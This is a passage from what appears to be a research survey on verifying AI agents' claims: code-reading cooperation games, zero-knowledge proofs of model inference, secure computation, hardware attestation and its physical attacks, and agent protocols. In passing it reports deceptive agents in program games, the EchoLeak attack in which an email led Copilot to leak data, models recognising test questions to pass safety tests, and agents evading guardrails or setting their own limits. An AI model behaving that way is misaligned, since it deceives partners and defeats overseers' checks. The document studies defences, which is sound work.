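The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. They and the plain payoff maximisers gained only moderately at the expense of the cooperative agents. When the researchers simulated which types would spread, the payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

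These results do not show that reading code increased cooperation. Every agent always had full access to the other's code, so there was no comparison with less access. The agents also met repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation without any transparency. The programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often variants of tit-for-tat. The agents still responded to each other's earlier programs when they wrote new ones, but a program that ignores the code it receives can punish an opponent for switching only after the opponent has defected.

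### Other ways to get language models to cooperate

Tewolde (2026), in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, compares several ways of supporting cooperation on the same games. Six language models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini with its reasoning mode on and off, made more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 means that everyone defected and 1 means full cooperation. The averages over four social dilemmas were:

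| Mechanism | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 0.227 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own recent history | 0.321 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 |
| Mediation (a third party acts for those who delegate to it) | 0.695 |
| Contracting (payments that depend on what each player does) | 0.801 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. Reputation is the mechanism closest to transparency, because it shows an agent more about its partner. Models cooperated less when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners, and their partners in turn, than when it covered only the partner. Tewolde suggests that the extra history became clutter. With both versions, the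 models expressed uncertainty about the other player's intentions in their reasoning far more often than with the other mechanisms. Tewolde compared only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a better-designed reputation system might do well.

The comparison did not include code reading. Kundu and colleagues later tested similarity scores on roughly the same scale, with slightly different models. Scores that the researchers computed from answers to moral questions or a personality test reached about 0.72, a little better than mediation, while scores from the hard exam questions achieved almost nothing. The best result, 0.80, matched contracting. It came from models that judged how similar they were after reading each other's explanations on the personality test, though they often overestimated their similarity.

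Contracting may suit language models because an agent doesn't have to predict what the other will do. Suppose that, in the file-swapping example, a player who sends junk must pay the other 0.6. If B sends a genuine file, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0.9 by cheating. If B sends junk, A gets 0.1 by sending a genuine file and 0 by cheating. A does better by sending a genuine file in either case, so it doesn't need to know anything about B's weights, code or intentions. It only needs evidence that the payment will be made, which the rules of the game guaranteed in the experiment.

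## Proving a claim about a model without revealing the model

Cryptography lets a model's owner prove a claim about the model to another party without sharing its weights, which would let that party copy it. For example, the owner can prove that this model wrote a particular reply, or that it answered at least 90 of 100 test questions correctly. Such proofs have a commercial use, according to *zkGPT* by Qu, Sun and colleagues, because a company selling access to a large model could save money by answering with a smaller one.

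### From commitment to proof

The owner and the checker go through five steps.

1. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. This is a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, so the owner can't later swap in others.
2. The owner states a claim, such as "the model with this commitment, given this prompt, produced this reply".
3. The owner turns the computation into constraints, which are equations that all hold only if every step is correct.
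4. The owner produces a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy the constraints.
5. The checker runs a program on the commitment, the claim and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the standard requirements for a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim will convince the checker. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim will fail, however it cheats, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. The formal test for zero knowledge is whether the checker could have written a realistic record of the exchange alone, without the prover's secret.

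In many of these protocols, the checker must send random numbers partway through. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover instead computes these numbers from a hash (a short digest) of everything it has committed to so far. The prover can then publish a single proof that anyone can check later.

### A model with one layer

Suppose a bank's agent decides on loans with a tiny model. The model reads two numbers about an applicant, *a* and *b*, and computes two scores:

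approve = 3*a* + 2*b*
refuse = *a* + 5*b*

The model chooses the outcome with the higher score. The bank keeps the weights 3, 2, 1 and 5 secret. An applicant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 gets scores of 7 and 11, so the model refuses. An applicant with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1 gets 14 and 9, so the model approves.

A checker could recompute each score, but there is a shortcut that saves a great deal of work in large models. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses it for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model. It packs the four scores into one expression in a variable *z*. If the scores are right, this equation holds for every *z*:

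7 + 11*z* + 14*z*² + 9*z*³ = (1 + 4*z*²)(3 + *z*) + (2 + *z*²)(2 + 5*z*)

In each product on the right side, the first bracket holds the applicants' numbers and the second holds the weights. The checker picks a random *z* and tests the equation only at that value. At *z* = 10, the left side is 10,517, and the right side is 401 × 13 + 102 × 52, which is also 10,517.

The bank must fix the scores before it learns *z*. If it knew that *z* would be 10, it could turn the first applicant's refusal into an approval by claiming scores of 17 and 10. The left side would still be 10,517, because 17 + 10 × 10 equals 7 + 11 × 10. At any other value of *z*, the false scores would fail the check. Two different sets of four scores can agree at no more than three values of *z*, and real systems choose *z* from so many values that landing on one of those three is practically impossible.

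The check as described uses the weights. To hide them, the bank can publish a Pedersen commitment to each weight *w*, which is *w*G + *r*H, where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a random number that only the bank knows. The random part hides *w* completely. To find another number that fits the same commitment, the bank would have to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

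Adding two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. So the checker can take 401 times the commitment to 3, 4,010 times the commitment to 1, 102 times the commitment to 2 and 1,020 times the commitment to 5, and add the results without knowing the weights. The sum should be a commitment to 10,517. The bank then reveals the matching combination of its random numbers so the checker can confirm the total.

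This zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the scores reveal. In this example, though, the scores reveal all four weights, because two applicants with two scores each give four equations in four unknowns. The bank would do better to commit to the scores as well and prove only which one is higher. For the first applicant, it would prove that the refusal score minus the approval score, 11 − 7 = 4, is not negative. It can do this by committing to the binary digits 1, 0 and 0, then proving that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the difference. It could not prove in the same way that the approval score was higher, because the difference would then be −4, which has no such digits.

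### From one layer to a language model

In a deep network, the later layers multiply secret weights by secret intermediate results, and a checker can't verify those products just by adding commitments. Many systems use a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about one random point. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For steps that aren't sums or products, such as the exponentials in a language model's attention layers, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed public table.

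Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a number that reaches the prime wraps around to zero. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime just below 2³¹ because small primes make proving fast. However, a single sum in a language model can reach 2³⁰. If a sum could exceed the prime, an equation might hold modulo the prime even though the actual numbers were wrong, and a cheating prover could exploit this. *Sable* therefore proves bounds on the quantities in every equation.

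The computation must also be exact. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change slightly with the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. One changed word can change every word after it. Provers therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token (a word or piece of a word) as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two related models, the whole-number version came within 1.7 percentage points of the original on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. The proof therefore covers a close approximation of the original model, and the owner has to generate replies with that approximation if it wants to prove them.

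### What proofs of inference cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved inference (running a trained model on an input) for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that proving takes roughly 15 minutes for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with a 2,048-token input, while the model needs less than 0.1 seconds per token to run. In a later comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a proving time of 388.3 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter version. The proof is 183 kB and takes 2.36 seconds to check.

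Wang's 2025 framework is designed to cover all of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its proofs are only 32 to 36 kB, and each takes less than 0.4 seconds to check. But Wang timed only separate components, on an input of 24 tokens, and reports no time for a complete inference. Proving the multiplication of the input by one weight matrix took about 57 hours (204,138 seconds), and the attention part of each layer needs eleven matrix products. About 95 per cent of the 57 hours was spent on the weights, and Wang says later proofs can reuse that part. But reusing it seems to mean keeping the same *z*, and a prover that knows *z* in advance can fit false outputs to it, as the bank could, unless another part of the protocol prevents this. Wang ran the proofs on an ordinary processor and expects graphics processors (GPUs) to make them several orders of magnitude faster.

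*NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes per proof for a model the size of GPT-2 spread over 12 GPUs, but its complete measurements stop at a layer width of 128, while GPT-2's is 768. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points this out, and also warns that outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks published by the company Attestable or review its proof system.

Two systems from late 2026 are much better documented. Solberg used one of them, Sable, to prove the computation of a 4,096-token sequence by Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. A 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof for the shorter sequence would cost about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. It is large, at 134.8 MiB, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge.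 Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proved replies by Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. One GPU handled about 110 tokens per second, and proving took about 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Solberg adds that FlashProve reaches about 110 tokens per second by working on 24 requests at once, so a batch takes more than three and a half minutes. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according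 to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve's commitment takes 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests, after which the owner must make a new one to keep the weights hidden. A follow-up design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), removes this limit by moving the checks on the committed weights inside the proof. But it needs at least 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

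By default, a FlashProve proof checks that one token of a reply is the model's most likely choice. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. Solberg points out that the system doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. Small differences between the two versions explain this. If they disagree at 6.8 per cent of positions, the lower of two rates that Solberg quotes for FlashProve, and the disagreements are independent, a 100-token reply matches throughout less than once in 1,000 times. If a proof required a match at every token, an honest company's ordinary replies would fail and the company would appear to be cheating.

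### Cheaper checks

A prover can save time by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests this on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by proving a random sample of layers. The prover must commit to the whole computation before it learns which layers the checker will draw. Sampling works well against a company that swaps in a smaller model, because the swap affects every layer. It works poorly against a change to one layer, which would go undetected nine times in ten if the checker drew 8 of a model's 80 layers.

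*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that opens only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking it takes 12.44 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs minutes for the same model. But the proof includes some of the weights and gives a weaker guarantee.

Checkers can also test only a sample of replies. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), the checker re-runs recorded requests and compares the results, which requires access to the model. Zhou's formula implies that if an agent departs from its declared model on more than about 3 per cent of requests, it has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 random checks. The same reasoning applies to proving a random sample of replies. At FlashProve's cost, proving one reply in 100 would add roughly 70 to 95 per cent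 to the GPU bill.

Checking a sample afterwards deters cheating only if the cheater has something to lose. In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Bobble gets $25,000 by being honest and $150,000 by stealing. If Alice could detect a theft only one time in 100, the penalty would have to exceed $12.5 million to deter Bobble. An agent in a one-off deal may be able to avoid such a penalty, so it would need to supply the proof before the deal goes through. Trusted hardware can attest to a computation with far less overhead than a proof, but only to someone who trusts the hardware.

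### Evaluation and training

The owner can prove that its model passed a test by putting the whole test inside the proof. It commits to the weights, receives 100 questions, and proves that the committed model produced the answers. Within the same proof, it compares each answer with the key, counts the matches, and shows that the count minus 90 is not negative, as the bank did with its scores. The checker learns that the model passed but not which questions it got wrong. The owner must not see the questions before it commits, or it could train the model on them.

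Proving time grows with the length of the test. At FlashProve's speed, a test of 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one GPU, not counting the work of comparing the answers. That is practical for a test that a developer runs once per model. Comparing answers is simple for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers need a judge.

In a similar task, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, proved the scores of reward models, which rate other models' answers. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Proofs took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to make and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check. The provable models ranked pairs of answers the same way as the originals 93.5 to 99 per cent of the time, and the disagreements could matter when two answers are close.

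Proofs of training are less developed. A *proof of training* is evidence of how the owner produced the weights, not only of what the weights do. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. Proving the operations the paper covers for a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest.

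A large training run may process a trillion tokens, or about two billion stretches of 512 tokens. At 130.6 seconds each, proving all of them would take one machine about 8,000 years. A developer could instead commit to the weights at intervals during training and prove only the steps a checker picks at random. This has the same strengths and weaknesses as sampling layers.

The table compares these measurements with those for Gopalakrishna's proof that a private number is below a limit, which involves no model. The hardware and the claims differ, so the rows give only orders of magnitude, not a ranking.

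| System | Claim | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Inference, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Solberg's Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | 1,024-token request, 17 billion active parameters | about 220 s for 24 requests | 18.78 MB | 17 s |
| Liao and colleagues | Reward score, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 49.8–206.1 s | not given here | 1.94–5.11 s |
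| Gopalakrishna | A private number is below a limit | 6.2 ms | 608 bytes | 1.0 ms |

### Computing a joint result

In all of these proofs, one side holds the secret. Two agents may instead each have a secret and want an answer that depends on both, such as whether a buyer's maximum price is at least a seller's minimum. Secure computation lets them learn the answer without showing each other their prices.

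Suppose prices run from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, the seller's minimum is 60 and the buyer's maximum is 80. The seller prepares ten locked boxes, one for each price, and puts "yes" in the boxes for 60 and above and "no" in the others. The buyer opens the box for 80 and finds "yes". A cryptographic protocol called oblivious transfer implements the boxes, ensuring that the buyer can open only one and that the seller can't tell which. The buyer learns only that the seller's minimum is at most 80. The seller learns the answer when the buyer passes it on.

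With billions of possible prices this would take billions of boxes, so practical protocols break the comparison into small steps on binary digits and hide the result of each step. Comparing two prices takes few enough steps to be practical, but running a language model this way takes much more work. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that secure computation between several parties adds significant overhead, much of it from the messages they must exchange. In a common design, the parties hold random-looking shares of every number. They can add two hidden numbers without communicating, but multiplying them requires exchanging messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications, layer after layer.

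Another approach, homomorphic encryption, allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. It needs fewer messages but much more computation. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) uses it to let an agent judge documents before buying them. Otherwise, either the agent would risk paying for a useless document, or the seller would have to give the document away by showing it first.

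Each seller encrypts its document under a key split between it and the buyer, so neither can decrypt anything alone. The buyer uses the encrypted document to compute a relevance score and a hash, which are also encrypted. The seller checks that decrypting these results would reveal nothing else, then helps the buyer decrypt them. The buyer picks the best document, and its seller sends a copy encrypted with a new key and a zero-knowledge proof that this key will decrypt the copy to a document with that hash. The buyer puts the payment into an automatic contract that pays the seller only when it reveals the key, and refunds the buyer if the seller misses a deadline.

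Secure computation hides the inputs but can't ensure that the parties enter them honestly. In the pricing example, the seller could put "yes" in every box. Protocols can guard against this by requiring each side to prove that it followed the rules, but a buyer can still enter a false maximum. After learning that the seller's minimum is at most 80, the buyer could find it exactly in three more rounds by halving the range each time. The parties need to limit how many times they run the protocol, or commit to their inputs before they start.

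### What a valid proof leaves open

A model can run its computation correctly and still give a false answer. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, calls this a semantic mismatch, because a proof of inference verifies the computation, while the user cares about the answer. Such a proof doesn't rule out harmful answers either, since a model that decides to cheat its partner can still prove that it ran the prescribed computation.

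Basu proposes having the software that runs an agent's tools sign a receipt for each call, so that the software can compare the agent's claims with what the tools returned. In tests with planted errors, this comparison caught 94.2 per cent of invented tool calls and 87.6 per cent of wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds of delay. The method works well for a user who controls the software, but it is less useful between strangers because anyone who holds the secret key needed to check a receipt can also forge one.

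The claim may also be true but irrelevant. Liao and colleagues state that their proof shows only that the score came from the declared model, not that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. A model may pass a safety test and still fail on other requests, especially if it can recognise test questions. Proving the score makes it more credible but no more informative. Some properties also can't be written as equations. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message to a client is appropriate, which takes judgement.

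Someone also has to choose the claim to be proved. Gopalakrishna imagines an agent that sets itself a huge spending limit and then truthfully proves that it stayed within that limit. In his system, a separate governance team signs each rule, and agents can prove compliance only with signed rules.

A proof about a model may not cover the whole agent that uses it. Zhou notes that an agent can acquire new tools while its program stays the same, so a proof about the program doesn't cover what the agent can now do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a zero-knowledge proof about a piece of code doesn't show that the agent on the other end is running that code. Proofs of inference can partly solve this problem. If the owner proves a test score for weights with a given commitment, and then proves that each reply came from weights with the same commitment, the checker knows that the replies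 come from the model that produced that score.

Such a proof works only if it ties each reply to its request. Liao and colleagues built a simple version that proved the computation but not the details that should tie a score to its context. When they made six kinds of substitution in those details, the proof stayed valid. Their full system rejected all six. Its proof still starts after the software has converted the text into numbers, so a provider could feed in the wrong text unless someone checks the conversion separately.

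A proof can also rest on false data. In Gopalakrishna's main case, a trading agent must show a risk agent that a client's order is worth no more than $10 million, without revealing the amount. The trading agent commits to the amount, $7.35 million in the example. The risk agent can use that commitment to compute a commitment to the headroom left under the limit, and the trading agent proves that neither number is negative. If the order is actually worth $12.5 million, the trading agent can't prove that this amount is within the limit, but it can commit to $7.35 million instead and give a valid proof for that number. The agent is bound to the number it committed to, but the proof doesn't show that this number matches the actual order.

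Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap, and considers it a bigger obstacle than the work of generating proofs. One remedy is to have the database that stores the order make the commitment and sign it, so that the trading agent never handles the number. The risk agent must then trust the database. The other remedy is to read the number and build the proof inside trusted hardware, which signs a statement identifying the program that did it. Gopalakrishna ties this statement to the proof so that replacing either one makes the pair invalid. He has tested the design only with a simulated signing authority, so the tests don't yet show how well real hardware would close the gap. Even with real hardware, the program would need a secure connection to the database, because a correct program can still receive a false number.

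## Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

The rules of a program game guarantee that each program receives the other's true code and that each program's output becomes its player's action. Real agents would have to establish both for themselves. As in Clifton's robot example, an agent may press a button that doesn't match its program's output.

Getting the true code is just as hard. Clifton suggests that an agent could let others inspect a copy of itself, but it could hand over a cooperative fake. Suppose agent B instead lets agent A read everything on the machine it communicates from. The program A finds there might still be a harmless copy of a more powerful original on another machine. A would have to look for every other copy, including any that are switched off and set to start later.

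A digital signature doesn't help if B controls the key, because B can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. A third party that both sides trust could run the machine and sign statements about it. Another option is trusted hardware, which keeps the key inside the processor, where B can't use it freely.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs code in isolation from the machine's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory. The owner can switch the virtual machine off but is not supposed to be able to read or alter what happens inside. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs extend this protection to the models that run on them. Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about the code it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*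 (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that works roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key that the machine's owner can't read. It also publishes certificates that let anyone check the key's signatures.
2. When B's program loads, the hardware computes a hash of the code, which engineers call the measurement.
3. The program answers A's request. It then asks the hardware for a report and supplies a hash of the request and the reply.
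4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and that hash.
5. A checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects for the code B has published, and compares the other hash with the request and reply it saw.

If A includes a random number in its request, B can't reuse an old report. Jin and colleagues tested the checks by altering the program, the report or the reply, and the checks caught all 210 attempts.

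The measurement has to cover more than the software, since the same software can load different models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design that also hashes the model's weights and prompt template, and compares the result with a list published in advance. A must also be able to rebuild exactly the same program file from B's published source code. Otherwise the hashes differ even if B is honest.

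With attestation, the program that cooperates only with a copy of itself could compare measurements instead of texts. DUPOC could read the published code and search for its proof, and the attestation would show that B's machine had loaded that code.

The program's output must also cause the action. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the protected program creates a new key pair and puts the public key in its report, so that outsiders can encrypt messages that only that program can read. A signing key could work in the same way. If B's bank makes payments only on instructions signed with a key that only the attested program holds, no other program can move the money. This ties the action to the program's output, but only for actions that require the key.

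### Attesting code that stays secret

Companies often won't publish their agents' code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that attestation then shows only that some program ran, not what kind of program it is. The survey describes a remedy in which an audit of the secret code ties its findings to the code's hash. Anyone who later receives an attestation report with the same hash knows that the findings apply to the running program.

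Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail program around a developer's secret agent. The guardrail checks the agent's replies and can block its tool calls. The hardware measures the guardrail, which then loads the agent and runs it under supervision. A user can confirm, without seeing the agent, that the guardrail ran.

Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails used in the experiments, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting harmful replies past it. The report also covers only what runs inside the protected region. In these experiments the agent reached its language model, GPT-5.1, over the internet, so a user still had to trust the model's provider.

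Schnabl and colleagues use the same hardware to run an auditor's secret test on a developer's secret model. The auditor and developer each send their material, encrypted, to a protected program that runs the test and publishes a signed result containing hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, another protected program checks that the model it has loaded has the same hash. Its report then links the model, the test score, the prompt and the reply. If the hardware is sound, this gives the user much the same assurance as proofs that the test score and each reply came from weights with the same cryptographic commitment.

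Their prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to fit the protected memory. It was slow, at 1.84 tokens a second, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on a similar processor without protection and $0.12 on a GPU, so protection roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for the rest of the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using such attestation on AI chips to satisfy a regulator still needs research and development.

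### What protection costs on GPUs

Newer measurements on GPUs are much more encouraging. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protection reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 GPUs by 4 to 8 per cent. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger penalty: a single H100 without protection produced 17.7 per cent more tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1 per cent more with a 30-billion-parameter one. They advise reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point.

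The lowest figures come from a company in the confidential-computing business. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models running on the same server with protection on and off. Protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 per cent, poorly configured inference by 30 to 40 per cent, and training by 10 to 13 per cent. The calculations ran at full speed, and the extra time went on encrypted communication between the main processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, the step took 2.41 times as long with protection when the main processor sent about 181 separate commands, and 1.04 times as long when the software recorded the commands and sent them as a single batch.

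These studies measured speed, not whether the protection holds. Even the largest of these slowdowns is tiny compared with that of cryptographic proof. Protection also costs little for small agents. The protected server that Jin and colleagues rented cost 19 cents an hour, which was 18.5 times as much as the cheapest server that could run their agent, and replies took 25 to 38 per cent longer.

Availability may be a bigger obstacle than price. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services that rent out models, offers attested inference to customers who call its models, so an agent that rents its model from either service can't use attestation to show a partner which model it is running.

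### Trusting the chip maker, the firmware and the owner

Anyone with the signing key can attest to anything, and the chip maker could do this because it sets up the keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same computation on several makers' hardware, so that the checker can choose whom to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it creates more ways for secrets to leak, because breaking any one of the processors exposes the model and the test.

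Customers also have to trust the firmware, which starts the machine before the agent's program loads. An employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this hardware, compares the large cloud providers in the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Google publishes the firmware file for its protected virtual machines and signs its measurements, but doesn't publish the source code, so customers can check that Google's firmware is running but not what it does. Microsoft has published the source code for the corresponding software on Azure, but customers can't confirm that the running version was built from it.

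Two attacks in autumn 2025 showed that much also depends on who physically controls the machine. Researchers with access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment extracted signing keys from Intel's attestation system. The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes and affected SGX, an older Intel technology. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes and affected current processors. The researchers used the stolen keys to forge reports, one of which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were meaningless. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also works against AMD's SEV-SNP and breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor. Intel and AMD say that their products aren't meant to protect against physical tampering, and according to the Ritual essay, Intel can't fix the weakness with an update.

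In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Bobble gains $125,000 more by stealing than by being honest. If Bobble keeps the server in its own office, that gain would cover the cost of the equipment needed to forge a report many times over, so Alice should give the report little weight. The report is better evidence if the server is in a large cloud company's guarded building, because Bobble's staff can't easily reach it there and the cloud company would probably lose more from a scandal than it could gain by helping Bobble cheat.

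Alice therefore needs to know where the server is, and an ordinary report doesn't tell her. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that an operator can combine valid reports from different machines to make a program seem to run somewhere it doesn't. The paper's design, which has a prototype on Google Cloud, ties the processor's report to a second signed statement from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies. Intel has published a scheme in which a data center's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but according to the Ritual essay, the tools for it had not yet shipped. Both approaches require the checker to trust the operator as well as the chip maker.

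Guarding the building that houses a processor doesn't stop every attack, because some attacks use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracts a root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

### A second system on another machine

A sound report describes one program on one machine, but B may run other programs that the report does not mention. If DUPOC proves that B's attested program will cooperate, the proof does not cover an unattested program that B runs elsewhere.

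This matters less for promises about something only the attested program controls. If B promises that only this program will read A's file, A can encrypt the file with the public key from the program's report, so B's other systems can't open it. A can also rely on B's promise to pay from an account that only the program can use, provided the account holds enough money.

A promise not to do something is much harder to check. If B promises not to attack A's network, B could break the promise from any of its machines. In the territorial dispute, B's promise not to grow stronger covers every factory it owns. A would need evidence about everything B has. Monitoring computing hardware in data centers is difficult for the same reason.

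### Changes after the check

B could also replace the attested program after A has checked it. A can guard against this by asking for a new report with each reply, or by accepting only messages signed with a key that the attested program created and never releases. In Jin and colleagues' system, producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5.

An agent's behavior can change even when its code doesn't. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain that an ordinary program's logic is separate from the data it reads, whereas the text a language model reads can change what the model does next. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. A hash of Copilot's code would have been the same before and after the email arrived.

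Installing new tools causes a similar problem, because an agent's credentials normally stay valid afterward. Zhou proposes a certificate containing a hash of the agent's list of tools. The system checks this hash against the current list each time the agent asks for access. This works best for open-source tools, because the hash covers their code. For closed-source tools, it covers only the public description, so a supplier could change how the tool works without changing the hash.

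*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's model, tools and prompt just before each run and refuses to start the run if any has changed. The system exists only as a simulation, and its checks are comparisons within a single program, not signed reports. It also doesn't recheck agents that a request reaches later. If the family's agent passes its request to the travel agency's agent, which passes it to a visa service's agent, checking the first leaves the other two unchecked. Zhou proves that a single unverifiable agent in the middle of such a chain breaks verification for every agent after it. Forough and colleagues list attestation across chains of agents among the field's open problems.

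*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to what an agent does as well as what it is. Its system, designed for agents on supercomputers, works out limits from the job an agent is authorised to do and attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. Ciliberto and colleagues' gatekeeper also checks actions, but it blocks forbidden ones before they happen. Blocking is more useful than an accurate record afterwards when an action is irreversible, such as sending a passport to the wrong recipient.

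### What agent protocols check

The protocols that agents use to find and deal with each other mostly cover identity and permission, and many organizations don't yet give their agents identities of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9 per cent of organizations do, while 45.6 per cent run agents on shared access keys.

A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol from Google, lets each agent publish an Agent Card, a document at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, skills and how to log in to it. The publisher can sign the card so that others can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but no independent party has to confirm the publisher's description of the agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a card stays online after the agent has lost its authority, unless its host takes it down. *Security Threat Modeling for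 Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a protocol called ANP, where a malicious agent can claim valuable skills to attract work.

MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects agents to tools and controls access with OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. *AIP* (2026) points out that OAuth identifies the last agent in a chain but doesn't record who authorised that agent. If the travel agency's agent uses a booking tool for the family, the tool can confirm that the agent has access, but not that the family approved the booking.

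The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further by having the user sign a mandate, which the agent shows to the payment service as evidence that a person authorised the purchase. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls AP2 the exception among current approaches because it takes steps towards a chain of authority that others can verify back to a human. A mandate for the trip could show the payment service that the family agreed to spend up to 2,000 euros, but not whether the agent chose a hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission.

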